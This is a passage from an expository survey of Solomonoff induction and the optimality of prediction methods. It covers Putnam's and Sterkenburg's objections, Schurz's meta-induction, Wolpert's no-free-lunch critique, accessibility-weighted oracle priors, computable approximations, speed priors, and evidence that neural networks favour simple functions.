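We could respond by accepting every predictor whose forecasts a program can approximate in the limit. M would then count as a method, but not an optimal one. With a halting oracle, we could calculate the forecasts of any such predictor and each time write down whichever bit it gives the lower probability. The resulting sequence is itself approximable in the limit, so another predictor in the enlarged pool forecasts it correctly. If we accept only forecasts that a program can approximate from below, no candidate is optimal, by the argument about runs of 1s. Sterkenburg shows that with stronger oracles, too, either the optimal predictor is missing from the pool or the pool has no optimal predictor.

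The reflective-oracle predictor that Kusum describes avoids this mismatch. But a forecaster with only a computer can't consult such an oracle, so this predictor is not a method in the sense that made optimality attractive.

### What it would be like to use such a method

Even a predictor whose forecasts could be approximated from below would be hard to use. Suppose that after an hour of calculation, the estimates are 0.6 for a 1 and 0.3 for a 0. With an ordinary predictor, the two true probabilities add up to 1, so the forecaster could wait until the estimates add up to nearly 1 and then know that both are accurate. A semimeasure's probabilities may add up to less than 1. The estimates might stay at 0.6 and 0.3 forever, and the forecaster could never rule out that they would still rise by up to 0.1 in total.

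At some point she has to stop calculating and announce a forecast. If she follows a computable rule for when to stop, she is using a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If her decisions to stop are not computable, no computer could carry out her method. If she waits for certainty, she may never make a prediction. The problem is worse with M, because its estimated forecasts can also fall.

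Sterkenburg therefore doubts that lower semicomputable semimeasures are a natural way to characterise possible methods. He considers the reply that M at least comes as close as possible to meeting both of Putnam's conditions. He answers that one could equally say M fails both, because it isn't computable and its pool includes things that aren't methods. If the conditions are real requirements, we should conclude that no universal prediction method exists.

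### Finite pools and new methods

Schurz avoids Putnam's argument by requiring his meta-inductivist to compete only with the methods accessible to her. If there are finitely many and all are computable, she can compute their mixture too. For log loss, equal weights on 1,000 methods guarantee a total loss at most 10 bits above that of the best one. Some computable sequence still defeats her, but the predictor that gets it right was not among the methods accessible to her.

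However, people invent new methods, and a guarantee that covers only the older ones doesn't show that a forecaster is doing as well as she now could. Sterkenburg (2019), in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, argues that Schurz therefore needs a notion of optimality that can deal with an expanding pool of methods.

For log loss, she can extend the guarantee by reserving weight for future methods. She gives the first method a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. She treats any method that doesn't yet exist as if it agreed with the mixture, so its weight stays the same until it arrives. From the day the tenth method appears, her loss exceeds that method's by at most 10 bits. But the bound is weaker for each later method, and she has to decide how much weight to reserve before she knows what the new methods will be.

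*Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction* (2025) lists several challenges to the proof of optimality, including expanding pools, unsuitable loss functions and the limits of human cognition. It also argues that even if the proof succeeds, the second step, from the optimality of meta-induction to the choice of ordinary induction, faces serious obstacles. Sterkenburg worries instead that this step justifies relying on induction only for now, since tomorrow's track record might favour another method. Schurz's 2024 paper responds by trying to extend the justification from predictions to generalisations.

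### Wolpert's objection

The computer scientist David Wolpert, who proved some of the best-known no-free-lunch theorems, has criticised Schurz's use of them. Schurz writes in *Inductive Scepticism and the Optimality of Meta-Induction* that one can regard these theorems as a mathematical proof of Hume's scepticism, since every method has the same expected success if all possible worlds are equally probable. Meta-induction should then be no better than guessing, which seems to conflict with its optimality.

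A three-bit example shows how the two results can both hold. Over all eight possible sequences, "always 1" makes 1.5 correct guesses on average, and so does the imitator who follows the leading method. On 000 the imitator gets two right while "always 1" gets none, but she does worse than "always 1" on other sequences, such as 010, where all her guesses are wrong. More sophisticated forms of meta-induction can't raise the average either, because if all sequences are equally probable, each new bit is a fair coin flip whatever came before.

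Optimality compares the meta-inductivist with the best accessible method on each sequence separately, and implies nothing about the average over sequences. In the long run, almost all sequences look like coin flips, and no method does noticeably better than chance on them. Following a track record helps on only a vanishing share of sequences.

Wolpert (2023), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, accepts that some free lunches exist and counts meta-induction among them. They depend on correlations between the errors of different algorithms. He mainly objects to a prior that he attributes to Schurz, which treats every proportion of 1s, rather than every sequence, as equally probable. Wolpert says that thousands of experiments in statistical physics contradict this prior, which is the one behind Laplace's rule. For example, if every proportion were equally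 probable, 100 gas molecules in a box would all be in the left half about once in 101 observations. Treating every arrangement as equally probable implies that this almost never happens, which agrees with experience.

Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, replies that Wolpert has misread him. He doesn't favour that prior, and meta-induction is "not bound to any particular prior distribution". He seems to be right about this, since a bound that holds on every sequence doesn't depend on how probable the sequences are. The physics therefore doesn't affect the theorem. But Wolpert's result also holds. Someone who considers all sequences equally probable expects no more correct guesses from meta-induction than from any other method, and the theorem gives her no reason to change her mind.

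Another reply is less convincing. SciPod's *Solving the Logical Conundrum of Inductive Inferences*, a popular account of work by Schurz and Thorn, states that the no-free-lunch theorem matters only in fully chaotic systems, which are much rarer than systems with some regularity. This reply relies on experience, as does Rathmanner and Hutter's reply to the same theorems, so it can't persuade a sceptic about induction.

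### What is left for simplicity

Simplicity can enter the optimality argument only through the starting weights. Predictors with short programs have the smallest regret bounds if they start with the most weight, but so would any other predictors that started with the most weight.

Favouring short programs also means something different here, because a predictor need not describe the process that produces the data. The barometer's rule fits in one line, while an accurate simulation of the atmosphere takes a very long program. Giving the barometer more weight at the start doesn't imply that the weather is simple or that the barometer is more likely to be right. At most, this weighting would support the methodological version of Occam's razor.

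Schurz's second step suggests another way to defend the razor. Scientists who prefer simple hypotheses have a good record, so a meta-inductivist should now give their methods more weight. A theorem supports this argument's reliance on track records, whereas a bare appeal to past success has no such support.

But a track record can't distinguish methods that have always agreed. Suppose one method has always preferred simple hypotheses, and another has made the same forecasts so far but will make the opposite ones from tomorrow on. Anyone can describe the second method, so it is accessible, and its record is just as good. If both started with the same weight, they still have the same weight today, and together they give tomorrow's two possible outcomes equal probability. The forecaster would lose one bit tomorrow and then know which method to trust. But a pool of all computable predictors contains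 such rivals for every future step, and how far she should discount them in advance depends entirely on the weights she started with.

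## Favouring accessible predictors instead of simple ones

The optimality theorems do not determine a mixture's starting weights. In September 2026, Ebtekar and colleagues proposed giving a predictor more weight the easier it is to reach from the information the forecaster already has, whether or not it is simple in any absolute sense.

### From simplicity to accessibility

They concede from the start that every prior favours what is short in some code. *The Wrong Razor* (2026), a conference paper that also looks for a replacement for the razor, proves a version of this for finite lists of hypotheses. For any positive weights a forecaster chooses, there is a code in which halving the weight for each extra bit of length reproduces those weights to within a factor of two.

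Ebtekar and colleagues therefore take up Schurz's idea that a forecaster competes only with the methods accessible to her. "Always predict 1" is accessible because it is simple, and a large software package is accessible because anyone can download it. A predictor that contains next year's sports results is not accessible.

They measure the accessibility of a piece of information by the length of the shortest pointer to it. One pointer to *Hamlet* is the full text. A compressed file is shorter, but it works only for a reader who can decompress it. A one-line download command is shorter still but requires an internet connection, while someone who has memorised the play needs only the words "Text of Hamlet". Access to more data does not always shorten the pointer. Jorge Luis Borges imagined a library containing every possible 410-page book, where directions to a particular book would be as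 complex as its text.

Deciding which programs an engineer "could" have written is harder. If physical laws determine her actions, she could have written only the program she did write. But if we compare her program with every program that anyone might type, she should have typed in the answers to the test. Ebtekar and colleagues take a middle course and count a predictor as accessible if a short program can describe it, given her information. She would have a reasonable chance of producing such a predictor by typing at random. Ebtekar and colleagues set no limit on running time, so a short program may search through all her data for a better predictor.

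### A universal machine with a data store

The formal version uses a universal machine U with two inputs, a program and an oracle q. The oracle is a string of bits that the program can consult, such as a snapshot of the World Wide Web. It is meant only to store data, unlike a halting oracle. U and q together make up the forecaster's information vantage point.

The new prior has the same definition as Solomonoff's, except that every program can read q:

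M_q(x) = the probability that U's output begins with x when its program consists of fair coin flips and its oracle is q

Ebtekar and colleagues call prediction with this prior "oracle Solomonoff induction". If the oracle contains a Python interpreter, a short program can find and run it, so hypotheses that are easy to write in Python get substantial weight even if U's own language is awkward.

When the store of data is finite, this is still ordinary Solomonoff induction, because we could build the data into the machine and get another universal machine that needs no oracle. The new definition makes explicit how much the forecaster's background information contributes.

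### Measuring what a predictor's code reveals

Suppose a rival predictor has the code p. To find out how much p reveals about the data x, we add p to the oracle and see how far the total loss falls:

I_q(p : x) = total loss of M_q on x − total loss of M_pq on x

Here M_pq is the predictor whose oracle holds both p and q. The difference is the algorithmic mutual information between p and x, relative to q. If adding p reduces the loss from 700 bits to 650, p contains 50 bits of information about x that q does not already provide.

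Ordinary information theory defines mutual information as an average over a probability distribution. Algorithmic mutual information applies to a single code and a single data sequence, so it requires no assumption about where either came from.

### Theorem 3 and its proof

Ebtekar and colleagues' Theorem 3 states that for every rival ν with code p, every oracle q and every finite data sequence x,

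total loss of M_q on x − total loss of ν on x ≤ I_q(p : x) + a constant

A rival can therefore do much better than M_q only if its code contains information that the oracle lacks about the data. The constant depends only on U.

The proof compares M_q with ν in three steps.

1. By definition, M_q loses exactly I_q(p : x) bits more than M_pq.
2. M_pq loses at most a constant number of bits more than M_p, the predictor whose oracle holds only p. Any program for the smaller oracle also works with the larger one after an instruction to ignore q. If that instruction takes 5 bits, the difference is at most 5 bits.
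3. M_p loses at most a constant number of bits more than ν. Since ν's code is in the oracle, the coin flips may happen to begin with the instruction "run the code in the oracle, using the remaining flips as its random bits". If this takes 8 bits, M_p gives every sequence at least 2⁻⁸ times the probability that ν gives it.

With these figures, M_q's regret is at most I_q(p : x) + 13 bits. The full theorem gives a slightly tighter bound because it also subtracts the information q adds for a predictor that already has p.

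Solomonoff's original regret bound depended on the length of the rival's code. Theorem 3 implies a similar bound, because I_q(p : x) is at most the number of bits needed to describe p given q, plus a constant. But I_q(p : x) can be far smaller than that, since most of a long code may have nothing to do with the data.

### Three rivals on one test

Suppose x consists of the answers to 1,000 true-or-false questions and M_q's total loss on them is 700 bits. The figures below leave out the constants.

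| | Answer key | Method with random bits | Library method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of code | 1,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits | 8,000,000 bits |
| Bits needed to describe the code, given the oracle | about 700 | about 1,000,000 | at most 160 |
| Information about the answers beyond the oracle | about 700 bits | almost none | at most 160 bits |

The answer key has the test answers written into its code, so its loss is zero and M_q's regret is 700 bits. If we added the key's code to the oracle, a short program could copy the answers and the loss would fall almost to zero. The code therefore contains about 700 bits of information about the answers, and the theorem permits exactly this regret. Someone without the answers could have written the key only by extraordinary luck.

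The next rival uses a simple method and stores a million random bits, perhaps to run simulations. Random bits produced independently of the test hardly ever help with it. Up to a constant factor, the chance that they reduce the loss by 20 bits or more is one in a million. M_q therefore almost certainly does about as well as this rival or better, although a bound based on code length would only limit its regret to a million bits, which is useless on a test where guessing loses 1,000.

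The library method is a one-megabyte package that a 20-character command retrieves from the oracle. The command takes 160 bits, so M_q's total loss can exceed the package's total loss by at most 160 bits. If the package loses 600 bits, the limit for M_q is 760, and its loss of 700 is within that. Without the oracle, the limit on M_q's extra loss would be about eight million bits, unless the package had a much shorter description.

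### Why a cleverer designer would not help

Ebtekar and colleagues prove that no short program can be relied on to produce useful information from nothing. If a designer's procedure has r bits of new code and can otherwise use only q and random bits, the predictor it produces contains, in expectation, at most r bits of information about x, plus a constant. A defender of the library method therefore can't rely on a short procedure to write a much better predictor before the test.

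To apply this result to people, they assume the physical Church-Turing thesis, which implies that whatever happens in an engineer's brain is also a computation. They are therefore assuming computability again, but now of the people who design predictors, while the data may come from any source. This assumption is easier to accept, although someone who thinks that human insight goes beyond computation would reject it.

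The result also bears on Sterkenburg's objection to Schurz, whose guarantee has to cope with a growing pool of methods. M_q already includes every method that a short program could derive from the present data, so its guarantee covers new ideas. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that, given unlimited computation, perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer, the design behind today's language models. But the guarantee does not cover new observations unless the forecaster updates the oracle. Someone in 1960 could not have calculated what later telescopes would record, so a rival with those records may beat a predictor whose oracle dates from 1960.

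Updating the oracle has a drawback. Suppose a forecaster has seen a million 0s, puts them in the oracle and starts predicting afresh. A program that prints a 1 is as short as before, so M_q gives a 1 at least some fixed probability, however many 0s the oracle holds. If she had instead treated the 0s as the beginning of the sequence, that program would already have failed, and the probability of a 1 would approach zero as the run of 0s grew.

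A predictor that starts afresh with each episode has a separate regret bound for each one, but its bound on total regret grows with the number of episodes. Against a rival with a 160-bit pointer, the total bound would be 8,000 bits over 50 episodes, compared with 160 bits for a predictor that treats them all as one sequence. The theorem applies to both predictors, so it doesn't determine how strongly a forecaster should expect a long-standing pattern to continue.

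### Whether this justifies the razor

Accessibility explains why someone might favour f₁(x) = x over the cubic f₂ in the modulo-19 puzzle. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that we can easily write a method that selects f₁ after seeing only that 4 goes to 4. A method that selects f₂ that early would have to contain information equivalent to all three observations, or about 13 bits. So from our vantage point, a forecaster who neglects f₂ is unlikely to lose to anyone she could have imitated.

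But this doesn't make it more likely that the function sends 0 to 0. Ebtekar and colleagues say they cannot be sure M_q will predict accurately, only that no realistic alternative will be much better. They also prove a version of the older convergence result, in which the excess loss depends on the number of bits needed to describe a computable source given q. They consider that result weaker because a forecaster's information limits which alternatives she could use, but not what may happen in the world.

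Their argument therefore supports a methodological principle. It gives a forecaster a reason to weight predictors by accessibility if she wants to do nearly as well as any method she could have used. Low regret against accessible rivals may be of little use to someone who wants to know which hypothesis is true, if all of those rivals predict badly.

The theorem also doesn't rule out Neth's gruesome machine. The theorem's constants come from a few fixed operations, such as ignoring part of the oracle, and Ebtekar and colleagues recommend choosing a U that gives these operations short codes. This improves on a constant that depends on an unknown translator between two arbitrary machines. But a machine can have short codes for all these operations and still give "ten 0s, then 1s" a shorter program than "always 0". Its predictor satisfies Theorem 3 with equally small constants, because the theorem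 also uses that machine to measure the information in each rival's code.

The guarantee also depends on log loss. It fails if a forecaster must predict 0 or 1 and is penalised for each mistake. On some sequences, her regret against "always 0" or "always 1" then grows without limit, even though both predictors have very short codes and so contain almost no information about the data. Ebtekar and colleagues speculate that a bound might still hold if it also counted information about the halting problem, but leave this to future work.

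### An ideal that nobody can compute

Like M, M_q is uncomputable, so it is not an accessible method. Some rivals that a program can approximate only in the limit also beat M_q by a wide margin on sequences designed to defeat it. Ebtekar and colleagues answer that these rivals need absurd amounts of time. If a rival's calculation stops at a fixed time, its advantage is at most the information in its code plus the bits needed to specify a sufficient time limit. About 60 bits can specify a Turing machine with six internal states, and one such machine runs for far more steps than any physical computer could. A rival whose forecasts settle within a feasible time can therefore gain only a few dozen bits in this way, plus a constant. *Announcing AIXI Labs*, a post introducing the safety lab where Ebtekar works, still lists as an open question whether other predictors of this kind are better than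 Solomonoff's.

Sterkenburg criticised the use of uncomputable ideals in March 2026, six months before the accessibility paper, so he was addressing the older theory. He compared the "gold standard" view to ideal epistemology, which proposes norms that no real reasoner can satisfy but everyone can try to approximate. He objected that Solomonoff's theory gives too little guidance on what to approximate. It justifies infinitely many universal predictors equally well, and for any computable method, one can choose a universal machine and finite limits on the calculation that make the method count as an approximation. Advising reasoners to approximate the ideal then amounts to little more than advising them to include as many hypotheses as possible.

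The accessibility argument resolves part of this complaint. On this argument, a forecaster should aim for the predictor that has her own information in its oracle. Once she has fixed U and q, she can no longer choose a machine to make whatever method she likes look like an approximation. But she still has to choose U, and Theorem 3 holds for every choice.

Sterkenburg also doubted that the ideal could guide practical work. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest using it to diagnose errors. If a program distinguishes water birds from land birds by the water in the background, we can ask whether M_q would make the same mistake with the same data. If it would, the program needs more information. If not, a better general method may exist. The distinction is useful, but no one can run M_q to find out which is true. An engineer would have to judge from a computable substitute, and Theorem 3 doesn't guarantee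 that the substitute makes the same mistakes as M_q.

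## Whether computable approximations keep the guarantees

The universal prior M is uncomputable, but computable functions can approximate the probabilities it gives to sequences increasingly well. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) repeats this point, which is the usual defence of M as a gold standard that nobody needs to compute exactly. M was attractive because it is reliable for every computable source and because predictors based on different machines eventually agree, but an approximation might have neither property.

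### Capping length and running time

The simplest approximation limits both the length of programs and their running time. A forecaster might run every program of up to 20 bits for a million steps, and add 2⁻ˡ for each minimal program of length l whose output begins with the data x. The calculation ends because there are about two million programs of up to 20 bits and each runs for a limited time. Raising either limit never lowers the estimate, which approaches M(x) as both limits grow.

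The time limit has to grow with the length of the data, because a program that runs for a million steps can't write more than a million bits. For example, the forecaster could allow n² steps for the first n bits, but this excludes every slower program.

Ebtekar and colleagues describe a version without a sharp cutoff. It runs all programs in parallel and gives all the programs that start with the same n bits a combined 2⁻ⁿ share of the computing time. A 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps finishes after about a billion total steps, while a 100-bit program with the same running time finishes after about 10³³. The method therefore competes well only with programs that are both short and fast.

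No refinement removes the gap completely. Putnam's argument still shows that every computable predictor has a computable rival that takes only about as long to compute, and the predictor's regret relative to that rival can grow without limit.

### Neth's dilemma

Neth points out that two common defences of Solomonoff induction conflict. Advocates say that the choice of machine matters little because all Solomonoff priors converge, and that incomputability matters little because people can use computable approximations. But these approximations need not converge with one another.

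An approximation must be computable for anyone to use it. Neth also requires its probabilities to add up properly, since a forecaster whose probabilities don't can be led into bets that are certain to lose money. By Putnam's diagonal argument, every approximation that meets both requirements gives probability zero to some computable infinite sequence. Different approximations may rule out different sequences. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem guarantees convergence for Solomonoff priors, but it requires that neither prior give probability zero to anything to which the other gives positive probability, so the guarantee no longer extends to these approximations.

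His example uses two very simple priors. The first treats every bit as a fair coin flip. If ties count as forecasts of 1, Putnam's construction produces a 0 every time, and this prior gives the infinite sequence of 0s probability zero. The second prior gives that sequence probability 1. After a million 0s, the first prior still gives another 0 a probability of 1/2, while the second gives it 1.

We can make the second prior less dogmatic by dividing its weight equally between "always 0" and a fair coin. After ten 0s, it gives probability 0.999 to the prediction that only 0s will follow. The pure coin prior gives this prediction zero, so each further 0 brings the two closer to complete disagreement. Neth cites a general theorem of this kind by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart. If one prior gives positive probability to something that another rules out, the first must also give positive probability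 to their disagreement growing towards the maximum as they see the same evidence. In the example, that probability is 1/2, the weight of "always 0".

Advocates therefore have to choose between guaranteed convergence and predictors that people can use. If they rely on approximations, the difference between a natural machine and a "gruesome" one may last forever, and so may the difference between two ways of approximating the same machine's prior.

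One possible response is to accept only approximations that rule out the same possibilities. Neth answers that all of them would then exclude some computable sequence in advance. Their agreement would depend on an assumption stronger than computability, and the theory was meant to avoid such assumptions. Another response is that M is the forecaster's real prior and the approximation is only a tool for reporting it. Neth grants that this would solve the problem, but he doubts that any physical agent can have an uncomputable prior.

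The dilemma shows that convergence isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't show that convergence is rare. If two approximations both give the true source positive weight, both converge to its probabilities and so to each other. They can keep disagreeing only on data that at least one of them cannot learn. For example, two forecasters whose limits allow the hypothesis "always 0" will come to agree about a run of 0s, whichever machines they use.

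### When anything counts as an approximation

Sterkenburg argues that any computable predictor, even a fair coin, can count as an approximation of M. Suppose a counter-inductivist always gives a probability of 0.9 to the opposite of the last bit. We can build a machine that produces his probabilities from the rest of its input if the first bit is 0. If the input begins with a thousand 1s, the machine imitates a natural universal machine, and on all other inputs it writes nothing. Like Müller's bad machine, it is still universal because it can imitate the natural one.

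If we approximate this machine's prior by ignoring all codes of 1,000 bits or more, only the counter-inductivist's method is left, so the approximation makes exactly his forecasts. Raising the limit would eventually bring in every other computable hypothesis, so his method is formally an early approximation to a Solomonoff predictor.

Sterkenburg uses this point to argue against the idea that machine learning is progressing towards the universal ideal. The field could be described that way whatever methods researchers had developed. Some researchers may have set out to approximate Solomonoff's predictor, but their motives don't show that the field is getting closer to it.

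The construction works only if we choose the machine after the method. If we fix a natural machine first, modest limits won't produce the counter-inductivist's forecasts. But we can't use reliability to choose that machine, because the uncomputable predictors of all universal machines are equally reliable for computable sources, and no computable approximation is reliable for all such sources. Sterkenburg observes that an argument for a particular machine or approximation then looks like an argument for a particular inductive assumption.

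### How much a small error can cost

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculated how much error an imperfect approximation can add. They assume that the data come from a universal mixture and that the approximation's expected total log loss is at most η bits higher than the mixture's. The approximation then adds at most about 0.7η to the total squared error, counting errors on both 0 and 1 and averaging over sources by their prior weights. For a single source of weight w, however, the added error can be of the order of η/w.

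Suppose η is 0.01 and a deterministic source begins with a sequence that has probability 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, under the mixture. If we then replace the mixture's next 10,485 forecasts on this source with 1/2, the expected loss rises by less than 0.01 bits, because the mixture so rarely produces this beginning. But on this source, the altered predictor loses 10,485 bits over those steps. The exact mixture loses only about 20 bits in total if the source's weight is also about 2⁻²⁰.

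The error bound for the exact mixture M grows in proportion to the length of the source's code, while the approximation's bound grows exponentially with that length. Li and Teng proved that this exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case for infinitely many computable sources. An approximation's guarantee is therefore useful mainly for sources with a high prior weight, so the choice of weights matters more than it does for M.

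The choice of machine also matters more for an approximation than for the exact mixture. Suppose each source's complexity differs by at most c bits between two machines, and we test an approximation based on one machine on sources weighted by the other's prior. The bound on the extra error is then of order c + 4ᶜη, compared with order c for the exact mixture. If c is 100, 4ᶜ is about 10⁶⁰, so even a tiny η makes the bound useless.

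No computable predictor can keep its expected extra loss below a fixed η forever. If one could, Li and Teng's bound would imply that it learns every computable sequence, which Putnam's argument rules out. For any fixed number of steps, some program keeps the loss below η, but no general procedure can keep finding such programs as the data get longer.

### Whether an unreachable ideal can still guide

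Sterkenburg's comparison with ideal epistemology, which the philosopher Jennifer Carr discussed in 2021, suggests a way to defend the ideal. For example, hardly anyone has perfectly consistent beliefs, but removing a contradiction still seems worthwhile.

This answers part of the objection, because a mixture doesn't have to be universal to be reliable for the sources it includes. Each hypothesis added on the way to the ideal also brings a benefit and can raise log loss only slightly. If a forecaster gives a new hypothesis a weight of 1/1,000 and scales down the others to make room, her total loss can rise by at most 0.0015 bits on any data, and her regret against the new hypothesis never exceeds 10 bits.

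But the comparison with consistency has limits, because an approximation can be extremely close to the ideal on average and still fail badly on the source a forecaster faces, as the altered predictor shows. Sterkenburg adds that the theory gives no guidance on which approximations predict better in the short term.

### Speed priors

A weaker guarantee is available for sources that are fast to compute. In 2002 Schmidhuber proposed a "speed prior", which gives low probability to data that take a long time to compute. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, studied his prior and introduced a variant:

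S(x) = the sum, over all programs p that print x, of 2^(−length of p) / (running time of p)

Doubling a program's running time lowers its contribution as much as adding one bit to its length. A 20-bit program that takes 2²⁰ steps contributes the same amount as a 30-bit program that takes 2¹⁰ steps.

Suppose a 100-bit program prints the first n bits of a sequence in n² steps. The speed prior gives those bits a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰/n², so its total loss is at most 100 + 2 log₂ n bits, or about 140 bits after a million symbols. The corresponding bound for M would stay at about 100 bits however long the sequence grew. Filan and colleagues proved that the speed prior's expected excess loss grows at most logarithmically for every source whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, which means in a number of steps no greater than some fixed power of the data's length.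 Errors in predicting such sources may continue forever, but they become increasingly rare.

A program can compute this prior to any desired accuracy, but the method they give takes doubly exponential time. For example, 2^(2ⁿ) exceeds 10³⁰⁰ at n = 10. Schmidhuber's original prior takes only exponential time, but they could prove a useful bound for it only on deterministic sequences.

Neither prior is computable in polynomial time, for the same reason that M is not computable. If either were, Putnam's construction would produce a sequence, computable in polynomial time, that the predictor would have to learn but would guess wrong at every step. Filan and colleagues contrast their prior with Vovk's 1989 prior, which runs in polynomial time. A forecaster using Vovk's prior has to choose a time limit in advance, and the prior may fail on sources that exceed that limit.

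Speed priors also make Neth's dilemma less severe. If two machines can imitate each other without much slowdown, their speed priors both have a total loss that grows only logarithmically with the sequence's length on any sequence that a program prints in polynomial time. Both then give the correct bit a probability close to 1, except at a share of steps that shrinks to zero. But this agreement depends on assuming that the source is fast to compute, a drawback Neth predicted.

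### Which advice survives

Sterkenburg asks whether it takes so much mathematics to arrive at the advice to include as many hypotheses as possible. Advocates would add that the hypotheses should be weighted by simplicity. He replies that every computable predictor already does this under some measure of simplicity, so the added advice rules out none of them unless someone specifies which measures are legitimate. He recommends that researchers examine the assumptions behind their methods and ask which kinds of data the methods suit.

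The advice to include many hypotheses is still useful, because following it adds little log loss, but it doesn't favour simple hypotheses. Li and Teng show that if a family of sources gets a tenth of the total weight, the bound on the average extra error, compared with a mixture devoted to that family, depends on that weight and on η, but not on how complex the members are. A forecaster who cares about a complicated family can guard against extra error by giving that family more weight.

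Limited computing power gives someone with no better leads a practical reason to try short programs first. A simple loop can generate all two million programs of up to 20 bits, but there are more than 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, far too many to test. This is a methodological use of Occam's razor, since it concerns the order of the search and not which hypothesis is likely to be true.

Even as a rule for searching, Occam's razor has to take running time into account. The speed prior penalizes a program that needs 4ⁿ steps to print n bits by two bits per symbol, while a fair coin loses only about one, so the program soon has almost no influence on the forecast, however short it is. A forecaster with limited time may therefore do better with a longer program that runs faster, although the program's speed is no evidence that it describes the true source.

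## What the theory can explain about trained neural networks

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps that reduce the network's errors on a set of examples. Large networks usually have more weights than training examples and can fit even random labels, so statistical learning theory's guarantees about small classes of functions don't apply to them. Yet trained networks usually do well on new cases. Histograms can also approximate any function, as Ebtekar and colleagues point out, so the often-cited theorems that networks can do this don't explain their success on new cases.

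A popular explanation of why neural networks generalize appeals to Occam's razor, and sometimes to Solomonoff induction. It combines three claims. The first is that networks favour simple functions, which experiments can test. The second is that networks generalize because of this preference, though whether the preference helps also depends on the data. The third is that Solomonoff's theorems explain or justify the networks' success. The evidence is good for the first claim, fairly good for the second in small networks, and weak for the third.

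### Functions produced by random weights

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) studies functions that take seven bits and return one. Seven bits give 128 possible inputs, so a list of 128 output bits describes each function completely, and there are 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The network had ten layers of 40 units, enough to compute any of these functions.

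They first left the network untrained. They drew all its weights at random from a bell curve, recorded which function resulted, and repeated this 100 million times. This gave them a prior, the probability P(f) that random weights produce the function f. They measured the complexity of each function with a Lempel-Ziv algorithm, a compression method that looks for repeated phrases in the list of answers. A list of 128 zeros compresses well, while an irregular list hardly compresses at all. The probabilities fell roughly exponentially with this complexity K:

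P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where a and b are constants.

Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis had already reported this pattern in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018). Besides Lempel-Ziv complexity, they measured a function's simplicity by the size of the shortest logical formula they could find for it, and by a measure based on how often its answer changes between neighbouring inputs. But the bias towards simple functions barely changed when they varied the random weights, so they couldn't tell whether it caused the good generalization or only accompanied it.

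Mingard and colleagues got around this by using a different activation function, the rule by which each unit turns its total input into an output. With tanh, a wider spread of initial weights makes the network chaotic and weakens its bias toward simple functions. They varied the standard deviation of the initial weights from 1 to 8.

### Why a strong preference can be too weak

Even with a spread of 8, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but this was not enough to offset the far greater number of complex functions.

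The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If each has a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, the two factors cancel, and all levels of complexity are about equally probable. The network with a spread of 1 came close to this. If the probability instead falls only as 2^(−0.8K), there are 2⁵⁰ times as many functions at complexity 100 as at complexity 50, and each is 2⁴⁰ times less probable, so together they are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as probable. Any particular simple function is still more probable than any particular complex one, but the network nearly always produces a complex one. The network with a spread of 8 behaved this way.

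Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and picking one at random does no better than chance on the test. When the target function was simple, networks with a spread of 1 made far fewer errors than networks with a spread of 8. When the target was very complex, both did badly. Over 1,000 runs from different random starting weights, the function that networks with a spread of 1 found most often was typically simpler than the target. Networks with a spread of 8 typically settled on functions more complex than the target.

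In another experiment, the researchers discarded every function above a chosen level of complexity. When they raised this limit above the target's complexity, the errors of the learner that picks at random grew steadily, which is what learning theory predicts for a growing class. The errors of the network with a spread of 1 hardly changed, because its prior already made the additional complex functions very improbable. This helps explain how a network can represent a very large class of functions and still avoid overfitting.

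### Whether the preference causes the success

A wider spread of weights might harm generalization in some other way. To check this, Mingard and colleagues used Bayes' rule to predict the results of training from the prior. A function with error rate ε fits m training examples with probability of about (1 − ε)ᵐ. They multiplied the prior probability of each level of complexity by this factor, averaged over the five most accurate functions they had found at that level. The result closely matched the complexity of the functions that trained networks learned, for several targets and training set sizes. Using one function or fifty instead of five made little difference.

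This is good evidence that the prior explains most of what happens in these small networks. They found a similar pattern in two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), where wider initial weights again produced more complex functions and more errors. For images, however, they had to measure complexity differently, by how densely the boundaries between categories are packed, and the networks were too large for them to calculate the Bayesian prediction. The case that the prior also explains the image results therefore rests on their resemblance to the results from the small networks.

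A preference for simple functions also helps only when the target is simple. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that a network that does better than chance on simple targets must do worse than chance on some others. Mingard and colleagues therefore attribute the success of neural networks to both this preference and structure in the data. They say their account is meant to explain why large networks generalize at all, but not why one design does better than another.

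### Whether training resembles random sampling

The Bayesian account treats a trained network as if someone had drawn random weights repeatedly until the network fit the examples. In practice, developers use gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error, and this could favour different functions.

Mingard and colleagues cite a 2021 study they helped carry out, in which gradient descent found each function roughly as often as random sampling would, across many data sets and network designs. The trained networks also closely matched an exact calculation for infinitely wide networks. Ebtekar and colleagues cite two papers, from 2023 and 2026, which found that networks chosen by random search generalize well. If so, good generalization doesn't require any special property of gradient descent.

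The agreement is only approximate, though, and the closest comparisons involve small networks. Mingard and colleagues note that training settings can cause smaller departures from random sampling. They also expect gradient descent to matter more at larger scales, because it lets a network learn useful features of the data. They think much of the progress in large models such as GPT-4 probably comes from inductive biases that training adds to those of the random starting weights. Their experiments therefore don't show that the bias toward simple functions in untrained networks accounts for the abilities of large language models.

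### Why simple functions might occupy more of the weight space

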